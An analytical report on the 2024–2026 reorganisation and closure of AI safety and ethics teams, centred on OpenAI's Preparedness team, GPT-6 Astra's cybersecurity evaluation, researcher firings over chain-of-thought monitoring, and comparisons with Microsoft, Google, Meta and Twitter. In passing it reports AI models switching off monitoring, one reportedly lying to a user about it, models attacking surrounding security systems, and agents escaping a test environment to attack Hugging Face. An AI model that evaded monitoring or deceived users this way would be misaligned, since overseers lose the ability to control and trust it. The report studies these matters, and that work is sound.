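The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* called this the second such merger in less than two years. Chen wrote that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions". Critics replied that a safety team inside research has less power to delay a product. OpenAI still had a head of Preparedness then, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*.

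In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July. Scandinaro stayed at the company in a narrower role, working on the implications of AI systems that improve themselves. Infobae connects the change with Sam Altman's instruction to staff to focus on ChatGPT and the company's main goals. Chloé Bakalar, who led OpenAI's ethics work, had left by then.

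Most outlets quoted only one sentence of OpenAI's denial. The spokesperson also told TNW that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement all reported to Jain, whom the spokesperson called "our head of safety".

Neither side disputes that the work goes on, split by subject, or that Scandinaro has moved to another job. Nobody appears to have lost a job. Neither side has said how many people belonged to Preparedness in June, or how many of them still work together. Without those figures, whether OpenAI disbanded the team depends on what the word means:

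- If a team is a name, Preparedness exists, because OpenAI says so.
- If a team needs a leader of its own, Preparedness probably ended in July. Jain is responsible for much more than this, and OpenAI has named no successor to Scandinaro.
- If a team is a group of people who work together every day, outsiders can't tell. The group may have scattered in July, or as early as 2025.
- If the word refers to the tests and reports, Preparedness continued.

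The tests continued, but the reorganisation did change how OpenAI oversees risk. Readers of the Financial Times could easily have assumed that the tests had stopped, while readers of the denial could have assumed that nothing had changed. According to TNW, OpenAI lost its overview, since no single team now sees every risk. OpenAI could answer that Jain does, although she has less time for this than a full-time head of Preparedness would.

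### The decision on GPT-6 Astra

The best evidence that the work continued came a month after the reported closure. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the company's next model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, making it the first model to reach Critical in any subject. OpenAI had released its first model at the High level in cybersecurity only in February.

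Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The evaluators suspected that some of those flaws were in Astra's training data, so they built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In studies with experts, it found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into complete attacks.

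This was a serious evaluation, and a Preparedness team should check for contaminated test data, but it doesn't show much about the effect of the reorganisation. OpenAI already had preliminary evidence about Astra in early August, so the evaluators probably relied on people and tools from before July. A model that builds complete attacks by itself is also easy to classify, and a weakened team would be more likely to misjudge one close to a threshold.

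The evaluators also designed a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, of whether a model given a nearly impossible task would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model to date". By October, OpenAI had disclosed two cases in which its models switched off monitoring systems while working, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. In one case, Astra reportedly lied to the user about it. Astra's perfect score on the test was therefore a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

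It is unclear whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development at the Critical level. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It held back larger runs for future versions of Astra until 28 August, four days before it declared Astra Critical. In its September post, OpenAI requires safeguards that stop malicious users and that quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model. This may be the Critical standard that the framework demanded. But OpenAI published it after restarting the training, so outsiders can't check whether it set the standard before the restart.

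OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) came out on 3 September, the day OpenAI released Astra. The company had not always been so prompt.

| | Before the July 2026 reorganisation | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | A head of Preparedness | A research leader for each subject, under Jain |
| Framework | Two versions, the second in April 2025 | OpenAI began a rewrite in August; no new version seems to have appeared by early December |
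| Safety reports | With GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5 and others; weeks late for deep research, a web-searching tool; none for GPT-4.1, which OpenAI said was not a leading model | Same day for GPT-6 Astra |
| Highest level reached | High | Critical, in cybersecurity |
| Tests described in public | Results in reports, and new benchmarks for other researchers | Results in company posts, including those of an internal benchmark |

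The table shows no decline. If anything, OpenAI disclosed more about Astra than about several earlier models, though it had more reason to after the summer's incidents. In April 2025, when the team certainly had a budget and a recent head, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was already cutting its testing time from months to days.

The rewrite of the framework is a more important test. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was already working on the new version on 18 August, the day it denied disbanding Preparedness, and that its new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release, and said that OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety standards.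 The post says that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, whereas the 2025 framework makes its review a fixed part of the procedure. The wording of a blog post doesn't change the rules, but the new framework should show whether the committee's role has shrunk.

### Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, resigned around the start of October after three and a half years and published his reasons in The Atlantic. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that OpenAI works by trial and error, fixing its safeguards after something goes wrong, and that this "guarantees periodic failures". He added that the failures were growing with the systems' abilities.

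Instead, he proposed learning from nuclear engineering and aviation, where designers assume that machines and people will fail and add enough backups that no single failure causes a disaster. One of his examples, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*, was a "kill switch" that had failed to stop an AI agent. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

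Robinson's complaint was about the company's whole approach, which predates the July merger, so it is weak evidence that the merger made things worse. His departure matters to the published record because he led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports.

### The October firings

On 1 October OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They worked on safety and alignment, and none was reported to be in Preparedness. All three had signed a 2025 paper arguing that developers should preserve the ability to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before it answers. Korbak and Balesni led the paper before they joined OpenAI, and its co-authors included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

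The dispute began over model designs that would allow more reasoning without writing it down. In August Balesni and colleagues proposed that companies agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. Balesni says that OpenAI let him discuss this with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the non-profit Redwood Research, and that he removed company secrets first. On 1 September The Information reported that Astra used a technique that left less of the model's thinking visible. OpenAI began a leak investigation, told Balesni that it suspected Greenblatt, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Greenblatt denies leaking anything.

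Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports both sides' accounts of the firings. OpenAI says the three researchers broke "clear policies for handling sensitive information" and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. Its security staff had found disappearing messages in some of their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI had not approved Signal for this work but said using it was not the only reason for the firings. The researchers say they never shared confidential information and that nobody told them in writing what they had mishandled.

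| | The reason the researcher reports | What complicates it |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | His communication with the non-profit METR | He was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face incident |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He says OpenAI had authorised his discussion with Greenblatt |
| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | She says she had asked OpenAI to remove her access; OpenAI says the access itself was not the problem |

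KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI told NPR all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. OpenAI has published no evidence for this. Balesni called the stated reasons a pretext. He later wrote that part of him wished it had been "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia", with no political motive. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't reveal without exposing the designs it wants to protect, but until it publishes some, outsiders can't tell which account is right.

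The firings came too late to affect METR and Redwood's August report on the Hugging Face incident, but they may affect later reports. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties, and auditors depend on such conversations. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three asked the company to keep working with outside evaluators and to preserve its ability to monitor its models. OpenAI said it strongly agreed.

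### Outside evaluators in November

On 12 September Altman had promised to match Anthropic, which was going to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out their terms:

- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice.
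- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.
- Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire analyses the internals of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the agreements fell well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators can't read the company's internal messages, they can speak only to some employees, and none of them is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. METR had asked to study internal incidents like the one at Hugging Face, and the agreed scope is narrower.

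Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it may say when OpenAI has refused. The three fired researchers regard the agreements as a retreat. Balesni recalled that in his last week he watched auditors negotiate for small improvements in access that OpenAI had already publicly promised.

None of the four assessments covers dangerous capabilities in biology, cybersecurity or self-improvement, so they don't replace Preparedness. Transluce and OpenAI plan a longer assessment in early 2027, in which Transluce would learn how test results affect the decision to release a model. Departures continued into December, when researcher Vie McCoy resigned over the speed of AI development, according to Amar Ujala's *ओपनएआई के शोधकर्ता ने दिया इस्तीफा*, which doesn't connect McCoy with any safety team.

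## Whether and why research-lab groups outlast product teams

Microsoft eliminated Ethics and Society, an ethics team among its product staff, in March 2023, but a group in its research division that studies related subjects is still active. This suggests that ethics and safety groups last longer in research labs than alongside product teams, though the evidence from other companies is much weaker.

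### The cases

| Group | Location | Years | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, FATE | Research | 2017 or earlier to the present | Active |
| Microsoft, Sociotechnical Alignment Center | Research | 2022 to the present | Active |
| Google, Ethical AI | Research | From 2017 | Lost both leaders by February 2021; Google put it under a new head along with nine other teams |
| OpenAI, Superalignment | Research | July 2023 to May 2024 | Dissolved, members reassigned |
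| Twitter, machine-learning ethics | Research, then alongside product teams from 2020 | Until November 2022 | Laid off |
| Microsoft, Ethics and Society | Product | 2019 or earlier to March 2023 | Mostly dispersed, the rest laid off |
| Meta, Responsible Innovation | Product | 2018 to September 2022 | Dissolved |

Four of these seven groups ended, including all three that were working with product staff at the time. If the four had ended at random, they would have included all three of those groups about 11% of the time (4 of the 35 possible sets of four).

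Two reasonable changes to the table weaken the pattern a lot. Twitter's team began in the research organisation, so it could count as a research group, and Google's team lost both its leaders, so it could count as ended. With both changes, five of the seven groups ended, including both remaining product teams. Chance alone would produce that result 48% of the time, because 10 of the 21 ways to pick five groups include both product teams.

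The difference in lifespan depends almost entirely on FATE. Superalignment ended after ten months, sooner than any of the product teams. Ethical AI had existed for about four years when it lost its leaders, and Responsible Innovation was about as old when Meta dissolved it. The cases are also skewed toward closures, because those are what journalists report. Any list compiled from the news would omit a product-side ethics team that has quietly lasted nine years.

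Comparisons within a single company are more informative, because both groups had the same executives and faced the same market. Microsoft cut its product team and kept its research group. Meta dissolved Responsible Innovation and dispersed its Responsible AI team, while researchers at FAIR, its laboratory, kept publishing about fairness. Both support the rule, though FAIR is a whole laboratory rather than an ethics team.

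Some teams were neither research-lab groups nor product teams. Meta's Responsible AI team and OpenAI's AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment teams served their whole companies, and all three ended. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI also serves the whole company, but it has grown. A group can evidently last without publishing research if the company has made its approval part of launching a product.

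Twitter's team is the hardest case to fit. TechPoint described its move out of the "research silo" as a sign that ethics had become a main priority of the company. By that account, the team moved closer to products because it was succeeding. Two years later Elon Musk bought the company and laid the team off. Kirsten Martin, who directs a technology ethics centre at the University of Notre Dame, told TechPoint that the cuts were unsurprising because Musk had bought Twitter to end its content-moderation policies. If she is right, staying in the research organisation would probably not have saved the team.

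### Microsoft's surviving group

Microsoft Research's FATE (fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics) group studies the effects of AI on society and draws on fields such as sociology, anthropology and law, according to its web page, *FATE*. The page dates from March 2017 and links to about 100 publications. Timnit Gebru was a postdoctoral researcher in the group before she joined Google's Ethical AI team, according to her biography from her time at Google.

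In late 2025, Hanna Wallach, a vice president at Microsoft Research and a member of FATE, advertised an internship and a postdoctoral position in the group (Wallach (2025)). That October, Microsoft's Montréal laboratory included FATE's subjects in a workshop with Mila, a research institute in the city.

However, Microsoft Research's published list of members shrank from eleven people in December 2025 to ten in February 2026, and to eight, one of them new, after an edit in May 2026. Names can disappear from a web page for many reasons, and some FATE researchers may be listed elsewhere, since Microsoft Research also counts FATE among the three research areas of its Montréal laboratory. But a group can also shrink without an announcement, as OpenAI's safety staff did in 2024.

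The group's most relevant recent work is *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, the August 2026 review of 161 studies. Five of its nine authors were on the May list. The review found that companies' responsible-AI work had become more professional and routine, and that more companies were using toolkits and guidelines. Staff still lacked training and support from their organisations, and few of the tools suited particular products.

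Wallach also founded the Sociotechnical Alignment Center (STAC) within Microsoft Research in 2022. It measures the risks and abilities of AI systems and works with FATE. Six of the eight members listed in February 2026 were applied scientists, and one was a linguist. According to Microsoft Research's *STAC*, research, product and policy work are "increasingly entwined," and the group puts its findings into practice through partnerships within the company.

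STAC complicates the comparison between research-lab groups and product teams, because a group can formally belong to a laboratory and spend much of its time on products. Microsoft set up STAC in its research division in the same year that it moved most of Ethics and Society elsewhere, and STAC also worked with product teams. Ethics and Society wrote rules and ran design exercises, while STAC develops measurements. But Microsoft was evidently willing to fund responsible-AI work that affected products, at least when researchers did it.

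### What responsible-AI staff told interviewers

Several interview studies describe what working in these jobs is like. None compares research groups with product teams, but they help explain why product teams are vulnerable.

For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed people who dealt with ethics inside technology companies. They called them "ethics owners", because companies call the person responsible for a project its owner. They found that the commitment to ethics conflicted with three older commitments in the industry and was at risk of being absorbed by them: meritocracy, technological solutionism (the belief that every problem has a technical fix) and market fundamentalism. In *Ethics Owners*, a follow-up report based on interviews and observation, Moss and Metcalf (2020) traced many of the difficulties to a mismatch of scale, because technology companies are good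 at solutions that work everywhere, while harms depend on particular circumstances.

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports on 26 interviews conducted in late 2019 with people from 19 organisations. One of the researchers was Rumman Chowdhury, then at the consultancy Accenture, who later ran Twitter's ethics team. Fourteen of the 26 interviewees worked only on responsible AI, and 11 volunteered for it on top of their official jobs. Interviewees most often said that their organisations acted only after bad publicity or other outside pressure. Most also said they had no measure that captured the value of their work. Some had left their organisations by October 2020.

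Rakova and colleagues excluded people whose jobs were purely research, so their study doesn't show whether researchers had an easier time. Their workshop for 13 small groups at a machine-learning conference led to a recommendation that people at several levels of a company should be able to veto a product. A veto would make an ethics team more effective, but it would also give product managers more reason to want the team gone.

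The most detailed account is *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023). The researchers contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, four of whom worked in machine learning without a focus on ethics. They also spent about 40 hours at talks and workshops. Many people declined to be interviewed, some because of non-disclosure agreements, so the sample probably underrepresents those with the most to lose. Andrew Smart, who co-wrote the study, worked at Google and had also co-written the 2020 paper on internal auditing.

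Their interviewees had little authority and had to win colleagues over one at a time. They described three obstacles:

- Launch dates came first. Product managers controlled the time and money, and they often consulted the ethics staff only when the model was already trained.
- Companies rewarded what they could count. An intern said his team had to prove that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restraining it. He never saw evidence that concrete.
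- Companies kept reorganising. The same intern had three bosses in three months, and each change could break the relationships on which ethics staff depended.

Ali and colleagues also contacted ten product managers at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one of them had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company.

This literature relies mainly on interviews. The 2026 review found only three studies in which researchers observed people at work and asked them about it, and two controlled experiments. As a result, there is plenty of evidence about what responsible-AI staff think of their employers, but much less about what happens to a product when those staff succeed or fail.

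### Possible reasons for survival

Conflict over launches is the best-supported explanation. A former ethics worker told Ali and colleagues that sometimes no vice president would back a team that was "getting in the way of somebody's product launch". John Montgomery cited pressure to launch quickly as his reason for cutting Microsoft's team. A research lab's paper on general questions of fairness doesn't delay a launch, and product teams often don't read it, as one industry researcher complained in 2024.

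But a research group can come into conflict with its company without delaying a launch. Google clashed with Gebru over a paper about a technology it wanted to sell, and Superalignment competed with OpenAI's product work for computing power. Researchers may be safe mainly while their work needs few resources and doesn't threaten the company's plans.

Publishing probably helps individual researchers more than it helps their groups. Researchers have results that managers can count. Most of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed did not, and some struggled to describe their work in a performance review. Published papers also make it easier to find another job, as the people who left Google and OpenAI did. That helps a research agenda survive, but a group whose members can leave easily may fall apart faster. Seven of the twelve people who wrote Superalignment's best-known paper had left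 OpenAI by August 2024, though not all by choice.

Platformer raised a legal explanation when it reported the Microsoft layoffs. Product teams write down risks as part of their job, and those documents could cause trouble in a lawsuit. The Image Creator memo, for example, warned before the launch that the tool could produce near-copies of artists' work. A general paper from a laboratory reveals less about what the company knew of a particular product. Still, Platformer was commenting on such teams in general and offered no evidence that legal risk influenced Microsoft. The company's Office of Responsible AI has since written reviews of hundreds of sensitive cases, which a court could presumably demand too. Some of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed found that the threat of bad publicity helped them get resources.

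Frequent reorganisations do more damage to work that depends on personal contacts, such as advising, than to research. An adviser may have to start again with people they don't know, whereas a researcher can usually finish a paper under a new manager. But research labs are reorganised too, as when Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind in 2023 and when OpenAI folded its safety teams into research twice in less than two years.

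The idea that companies protect their laboratories' budgets has the least evidence behind it. Microsoft cut about 4,800 jobs in July 2026 while restructuring parts of its commercial and Xbox businesses (KSL, *Microsoft joins AI-driven tech layoff wave with 4,800 job cuts*, 2026), which is consistent with a protected research division but doesn't establish one. In October it offered voluntary buyouts to 60,000 employees, roughly a quarter of its workforce (Deutscher, *Microsoft offers voluntary buyouts to 60,000 employees amid AI investments*, 2026). If researchers can accept the offer, FATE could shrink without any manager deciding that it should. OpenAI reportedly gave its Superalignment team far less computing power than it had promised, which is direct evidence against the idea that companies protect these budgets.

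TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team* gives outside analysts' guesses at other reasons for the breakup. Michael Bennett of Northeastern University suggested that the team may have contributed too little revenue, or that Meta expected new laws to make legal compliance more urgent than ethical advice. Revenue can't explain why research labs last, because FATE doesn't sell anything either. The second suggestion fits Microsoft, where the office that administers formal reviews outlasted the team that gave informal advice. Meta did not answer TechTarget's request for comment.

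A leader's seniority may also matter. Wallach is a vice president and belongs to both surviving groups at Microsoft. By contrast, Google's team lost its two leaders, and Superalignment lost its strongest advocate when Ilya Sutskever stopped coming to work. There are too few groups to separate the effect of having a well-placed leader from that of being in a research lab.

### What survival may cost

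A group might last because it avoids questions about current products that would embarrass its employer. The best evidence against this suspicion about FATE is *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit of commercial face-analysis services by Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, and Joy Buolamwini of MIT. It found that the services, including Microsoft's, made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. FATE lasted for years after the audit, which Rakova and colleagues cite as an example of outside criticism that can prompt companies to act.

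However, *Gender Shades* is one project, with a lead author outside the company, and it came out before Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI. The 2026 review is critical of companies, but it combines mostly interview-based studies of many employers and doesn't single out a Microsoft product. STAC works with product teams, so it may well find faults in Microsoft's systems, but outsiders would learn of them only if the company allowed it.

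Someone could check this by counting how many of FATE's publications test a named Microsoft product each year. A fall after 2019, when Microsoft first invested in OpenAI, would suggest growing caution but not prove it, since researchers also change subjects, and products built on language models are harder to test than a face-analysis service that returns one answer per picture.

Where a team sits in a company doesn't by itself determine how much criticism the company will accept. Twitter's and Google's ethics teams both worked in or near research, yet only Google tried to block a critical paper. The memo from Microsoft's Ethics and Society team went further than either team's papers in addressing a specific product that the company was about to launch. A research-lab group that never writes such a memo avoids the conflict that seems to have ended several product teams, but its employer loses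 the chance to fix the product before release.

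## The case that little of lasting value was lost

People who think these closures did little harm argue that the best research was already public, that the researchers took their skills elsewhere, and that safety work goes better inside the teams that build models. They also argue that some of the closed teams existed mainly for show and that some worked on problems nobody could yet solve.

The people who make these arguments disagree about almost everything else. Companies such as Meta and OpenAI say the work was valuable and continues. Academic critics say companies never meant some of it to matter. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI researcher, thought OpenAI's Superalignment staff had a "distorted view of reality", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI wipes out its super AI safety team*. If a team's work was only for show, its company had nothing of value to preserve, and if the problem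 it studied doesn't exist, it hardly matters that others can repeat the research. But each argument could be right about a different team.

### Work that others can repeat

The teams' publications may be the strongest defence of the closures, though no executive seems to have cited them. Model cards, the cropping audit and the weak-to-strong experiments were all public before the companies broke up the teams behind them, and practice in the industry went on improving. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, by Hanna Wallach and colleagues, reports that before 2022 few practitioners knew the free fairness-testing toolkits, such as Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AIF360. Studies since 2023 describe staff who use these tools in their daily work and adapt them. Some companies now count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets.

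The same review contains plenty of evidence that publishing a tool doesn't give people the skill to use it. In a 2022 study, practitioners tried to remove bias from a model by deleting the data on people's sex. This rarely works, because a hiring model can still infer sex from details such as a women's college or a gap in employment, and without the data nobody can check whether it makes more mistakes about women. In a 2023 study, practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to justify the model. More than 120 of the 161 papers found that even staff assigned to this work often lacked the expertise for it.

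Language models have made the problem worse, because practitioners struggle to define a fair output when a system can write almost anything. Somebody has to adapt the older methods, and a standing team is one way to fund that work. The review comes mostly from researchers at Microsoft Research, who have some interest in reporting progress, but it also describes the failures at length.

How far outsiders can replace a team depends mostly on what its work required. Some of that work needed a company's private data, live experiments on its users, unreleased models or the authority to review a launch.

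| Work | What it depended on | What outsiders can do | What they can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google: critique of language models | Published studies | All of it | — |
| Twitter: cropping audit | A model that Twitter released | All of it, for that model | Audit models that X keeps private |
| OpenAI: weak-to-strong experiments | Models of very different sizes | Run them on open models | Use OpenAI's largest models |
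| OpenAI: map of GPT-4's concepts | GPT-4's internal activations | Apply the method to open models | Look inside a closed model |
| Meta: fairness of content decisions | Facebook's own scores and its reviewers' judgements | Buy ads and compare who sees them | Compare cut-offs between groups of users |
| Twitter: political amplification | A permanent control group and view counts for the whole platform | Run experiments on up to about 5,000 volunteers | Change one ranking weight and measure the result |
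| Google: internal auditing | Staff interviews, unfinished systems, influence on launches | Test released models, or audit by invitation | Make a team write missing documents |
| Microsoft: Image Creator memo | A product before its launch | Test it after launch | Warn the developers in time |
| OpenAI: tests for dangerous capabilities | Unreleased models and a formal route to the people who decide | Test what the company shares | Test what it withholds |

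The argument from publication holds well for the first three rows but badly for the last four. It is also biased, because work that depends on private access is less likely to reach the public. The research people remember from these teams is therefore disproportionately the kind outsiders can repeat.

A sceptic can reply that authority inside a company was often worth little, as employees' account of the Image Creator memo suggests. Outsiders can also have authority over a company, as a US court had over Meta's housing ads until June 2026, although that arrangement covered one type of ad and required a lawsuit.

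### Skills that moved

If knowledge is mostly in people's heads, closing a team changes only where they use it. Many of the best-known researchers kept working on the same subjects. Mitchell continued working on model cards at Hugging Face, Leike and Kirchner continued working on weak-to-strong supervision at Anthropic, and Chowdhury kept running bias bounties.

But when Leike takes a job at Anthropic, somebody else doesn't get it. Suppose that companies pay for 100 posts in alignment research and one of them abolishes 10. Its rivals hire all ten researchers to fill vacancies they already had. Anyone who tracks only those ten will conclude that nothing was lost, but the field now has 90 posts, and ten other applicants are doing something else. The total stays at 100 only if the rivals create new posts.

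Gebru and Brundage each founded an institute after leaving a company, which created new posts. The net change in posts from OpenAI's departures is unknown, because Kokotajlo's count in Fortune covers the people who left but not how many extra people other employers hired as a result. The Next Web reported that OpenAI started a Safety Fellowship for external researchers in April 2026, which may have restored some places.

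The people whose later work is easy to follow are the ones with famous papers, so nobody can check this argument for most members of Microsoft's Ethics and Society team.

### Safety staff among the engineers

The companies' own argument is largely about timing. A separate team tends to see a model when it is nearly finished, and by then any objection means a delay. Someone who works on the model from the start can change the training data instead. When OpenAI merged safety with research in July 2026, Mark Chen, its chief research officer, gave staff another reason, which was that the company was training models faster and releasing them sooner. It therefore had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before", according to the memo quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). Meta's explanation in 2023 was vaguer. Its spokesman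 Jon Carvill said the changes would let the company "better scale to meet our future needs", according to The Decoder's *Meta splits Responsible AI team between generative AI and AI infrastructure*.

People with no stake in the decision have agreed with part of this argument. Two weeks after Superalignment's leaders quit, several AI safety experts told The Information that separating the team from the rest of OpenAI's research might have been a problem all along, partly because it can create an "us-versus-them dynamic". Kashyap Kompella, an industry analyst, told TechTarget that ethics staff and engineers would benefit from understanding each other's goals and constraints.

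The main objection is that an embedded specialist often answers to a manager whose success depends on the launch. Ali and colleagues call people in these jobs "ethics entrepreneurs", who carry much of the risk themselves. One person among engineers is more exposed than a team with its own boss. But a separate team can also lack power. Meta's Responsible AI team had "little autonomy" and a lot of red tape even before its members moved, according to a Business Insider report cited in ITPro's *Meta ditching its responsible AI team doesn't bode well*. Its staff may therefore have lost little authority when they moved.

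Chen's coordination problem could equally justify a central team that keeps track of everything. Kompella advises clients to have ethics staff join the engineers during development and a separate group oversee risk, law and compliance. Among the companies that broke up teams, Microsoft comes closest to this, with its Office of Responsible AI and its champions in product groups. OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, but its members were the chief executive, Sam Altman, and three other board members, so it was hardly independent of him.

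After OpenAI's Preparedness team was reportedly disbanded, TNW proposed judging the new structure by whether OpenAI announced its next pause itself or somebody else discovered it. OpenAI did well on the next big decision by announcing in September that Astra had reached the Critical level. But this test only covers how a company handles launches. Research on models that don't exist yet has no launch to influence, so it is the most likely to be neglected when its staff join teams with deadlines.

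OpenAI's record after 2024 is mixed on this point. Its interpretability researchers kept publishing for at least a year and a half after Superalignment closed. According to an article in Lawfare, the best explanation for the closure was that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the interpretability papers. It fits better with the shortage of computing power, and with the fact that the most direct continuation of the weak-to-strong experiment came from Anthropic.

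### Teams for show

"Ethics washing" means using the language of ethics to escape public scrutiny and regulation. Elettra Bietti of Harvard Law School, writing in *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022), applies the term to companies that hire "in-house moral philosophers who have little power to shape internal company policies" and to those that fund "fair" machine learning while cutting off work on what such systems do to society. If a team existed only to improve a company's reputation, the public lost nothing when it closed, and the company became a little more honest.

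*The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) cites a critic who saw the practice up close, Rodrigo Ochigame, a former graduate student at MIT. He wrote that recommendations by the Partnership on AI "aligned consistently with the corporate agenda", meaning that they turned political questions about criminal justice into technical ones. For example, a debate on whether courts should use risk scores at all can become a debate on how to make the scores more accurate. Someone from the Partnership also co-wrote Google's internal-auditing paper, so Ochigame's criticism bears indirectly on the teams' own research.

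Companies' public language is a poor guide to what they do. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, searched 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16 contained any form of the word "ethics", and 11 of those used it once. "Safe" and "safety" appeared 687 times in 2024, more than in any other year studied, yet OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams that year. These counts measure only word use, and they would tend to rise if OpenAI published more articles, but a reader judging the company's commitment by its website would have expected its safety teams to be doing well.

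The charge of ethics washing fits the teams less well. A company that wants an ethics team only for show has no use for a paper it then tries to suppress, as Google did, or for a memo about the legal and reputational risks of its next product. These teams often lacked power, as Bietti's definition implies, but they could still find things out. Bietti also warns against "ethics bashing", in which critics attack ethics washing so loosely that they dismiss ethical inquiry altogether. Her complaint about defunded work implies that closing a team that asked broad questions is a loss.

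Chowdhury has faced nearly the opposite accusation. In remarks quoted by the Berkman Klein Center, she said that people saw her team's work at Twitter as part of a "woke liberal agenda", when it was "actually being scientific work". A team can hardly have been both harmless and ornamental and a group of activists imposing its politics on the company.

### Problems too remote to solve

LeCun's argument applies only to Superalignment. When a departing OpenAI researcher called in May 2024 for urgent work on controlling AI much smarter than people, LeCun replied that the field first needed "a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat", according to Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*. He thought current systems lacked a cat's persistent memory and mental model of the physical world.

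The strongest form of the argument is that safety methods depend on a machine's design, and nobody knows how a superintelligent machine would be designed. According to the forum post *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, LeCun has proposed a different kind of system, which he claims would be safe and steerable. In January 2026 he was still warning that the industry's emphasis on language models led to a "dead end" (NYU (2026)). If he is right, methods for aligning language models may be useless for whatever replaces them, and OpenAI lost little by dropping the team.

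OpenAI's leaders did not make this argument. John Schulman, who took over Leike's role, believed in 2024 that AGI was possible within two or three years, and said that the company might have to slow down if it came early. The team could also run experiments without a superintelligence, as when CriticGPT found bugs in code that ChatGPT was already writing. AI agents have since escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, so AI systems became hard to control before anyone had settled whether they were smarter than a cat. However, ordinary security measures might have prevented that attack, and it doesn't show that OpenAI could have learned to supervise a superintelligence in four years. Anthropic's failure with a weak-to-strong method on a production model also gives some support to LeCun's doubt.

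A milder view is that such research can wait, because customers will pay for safety once they use AI for important things. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, finds some truth in the idea that safety will "take care of itself" in this way. But markets take time to adapt, and so does the technical work, while AI changes quickly. On that reasoning, a company that disbands a team now and recruits another when demand appears may start too late.

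### The comparison nobody can make

Nobody can observe what these teams would have produced if the companies had kept them, but similar groups that survived offer a rough comparison. Sony AI kept its ethics group, which published an image dataset two years after Meta released its last one and obtained consent more carefully than Meta had. A fairness team at Meta might have done something similar. But Google DeepMind kept its interpretability team, and that team still gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority, so some of the research that stopped after a closure would probably have stopped anyway. Companies that keep such groups may also differ from those that close them, for instance in how urgently they need to release a chatbot.

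Unfinished projects are better evidence because they show what a team was going to do. The closest thing to an identifiable loss is the Twitter team's inquiry into why the feed favoured right-wing politicians. However, the team had a year for the inquiry, with work on hold for part of that time, and published no answer.

How long outsiders take to catch up is another rough measure of what was lost. Other researchers published theoretical work on weak-to-strong generalisation about five months after OpenAI's experiment. Outsiders used volunteers' timelines to run a small version of Twitter's amplification study within about two years, but after five years nobody has explained the political gap that Twitter found.

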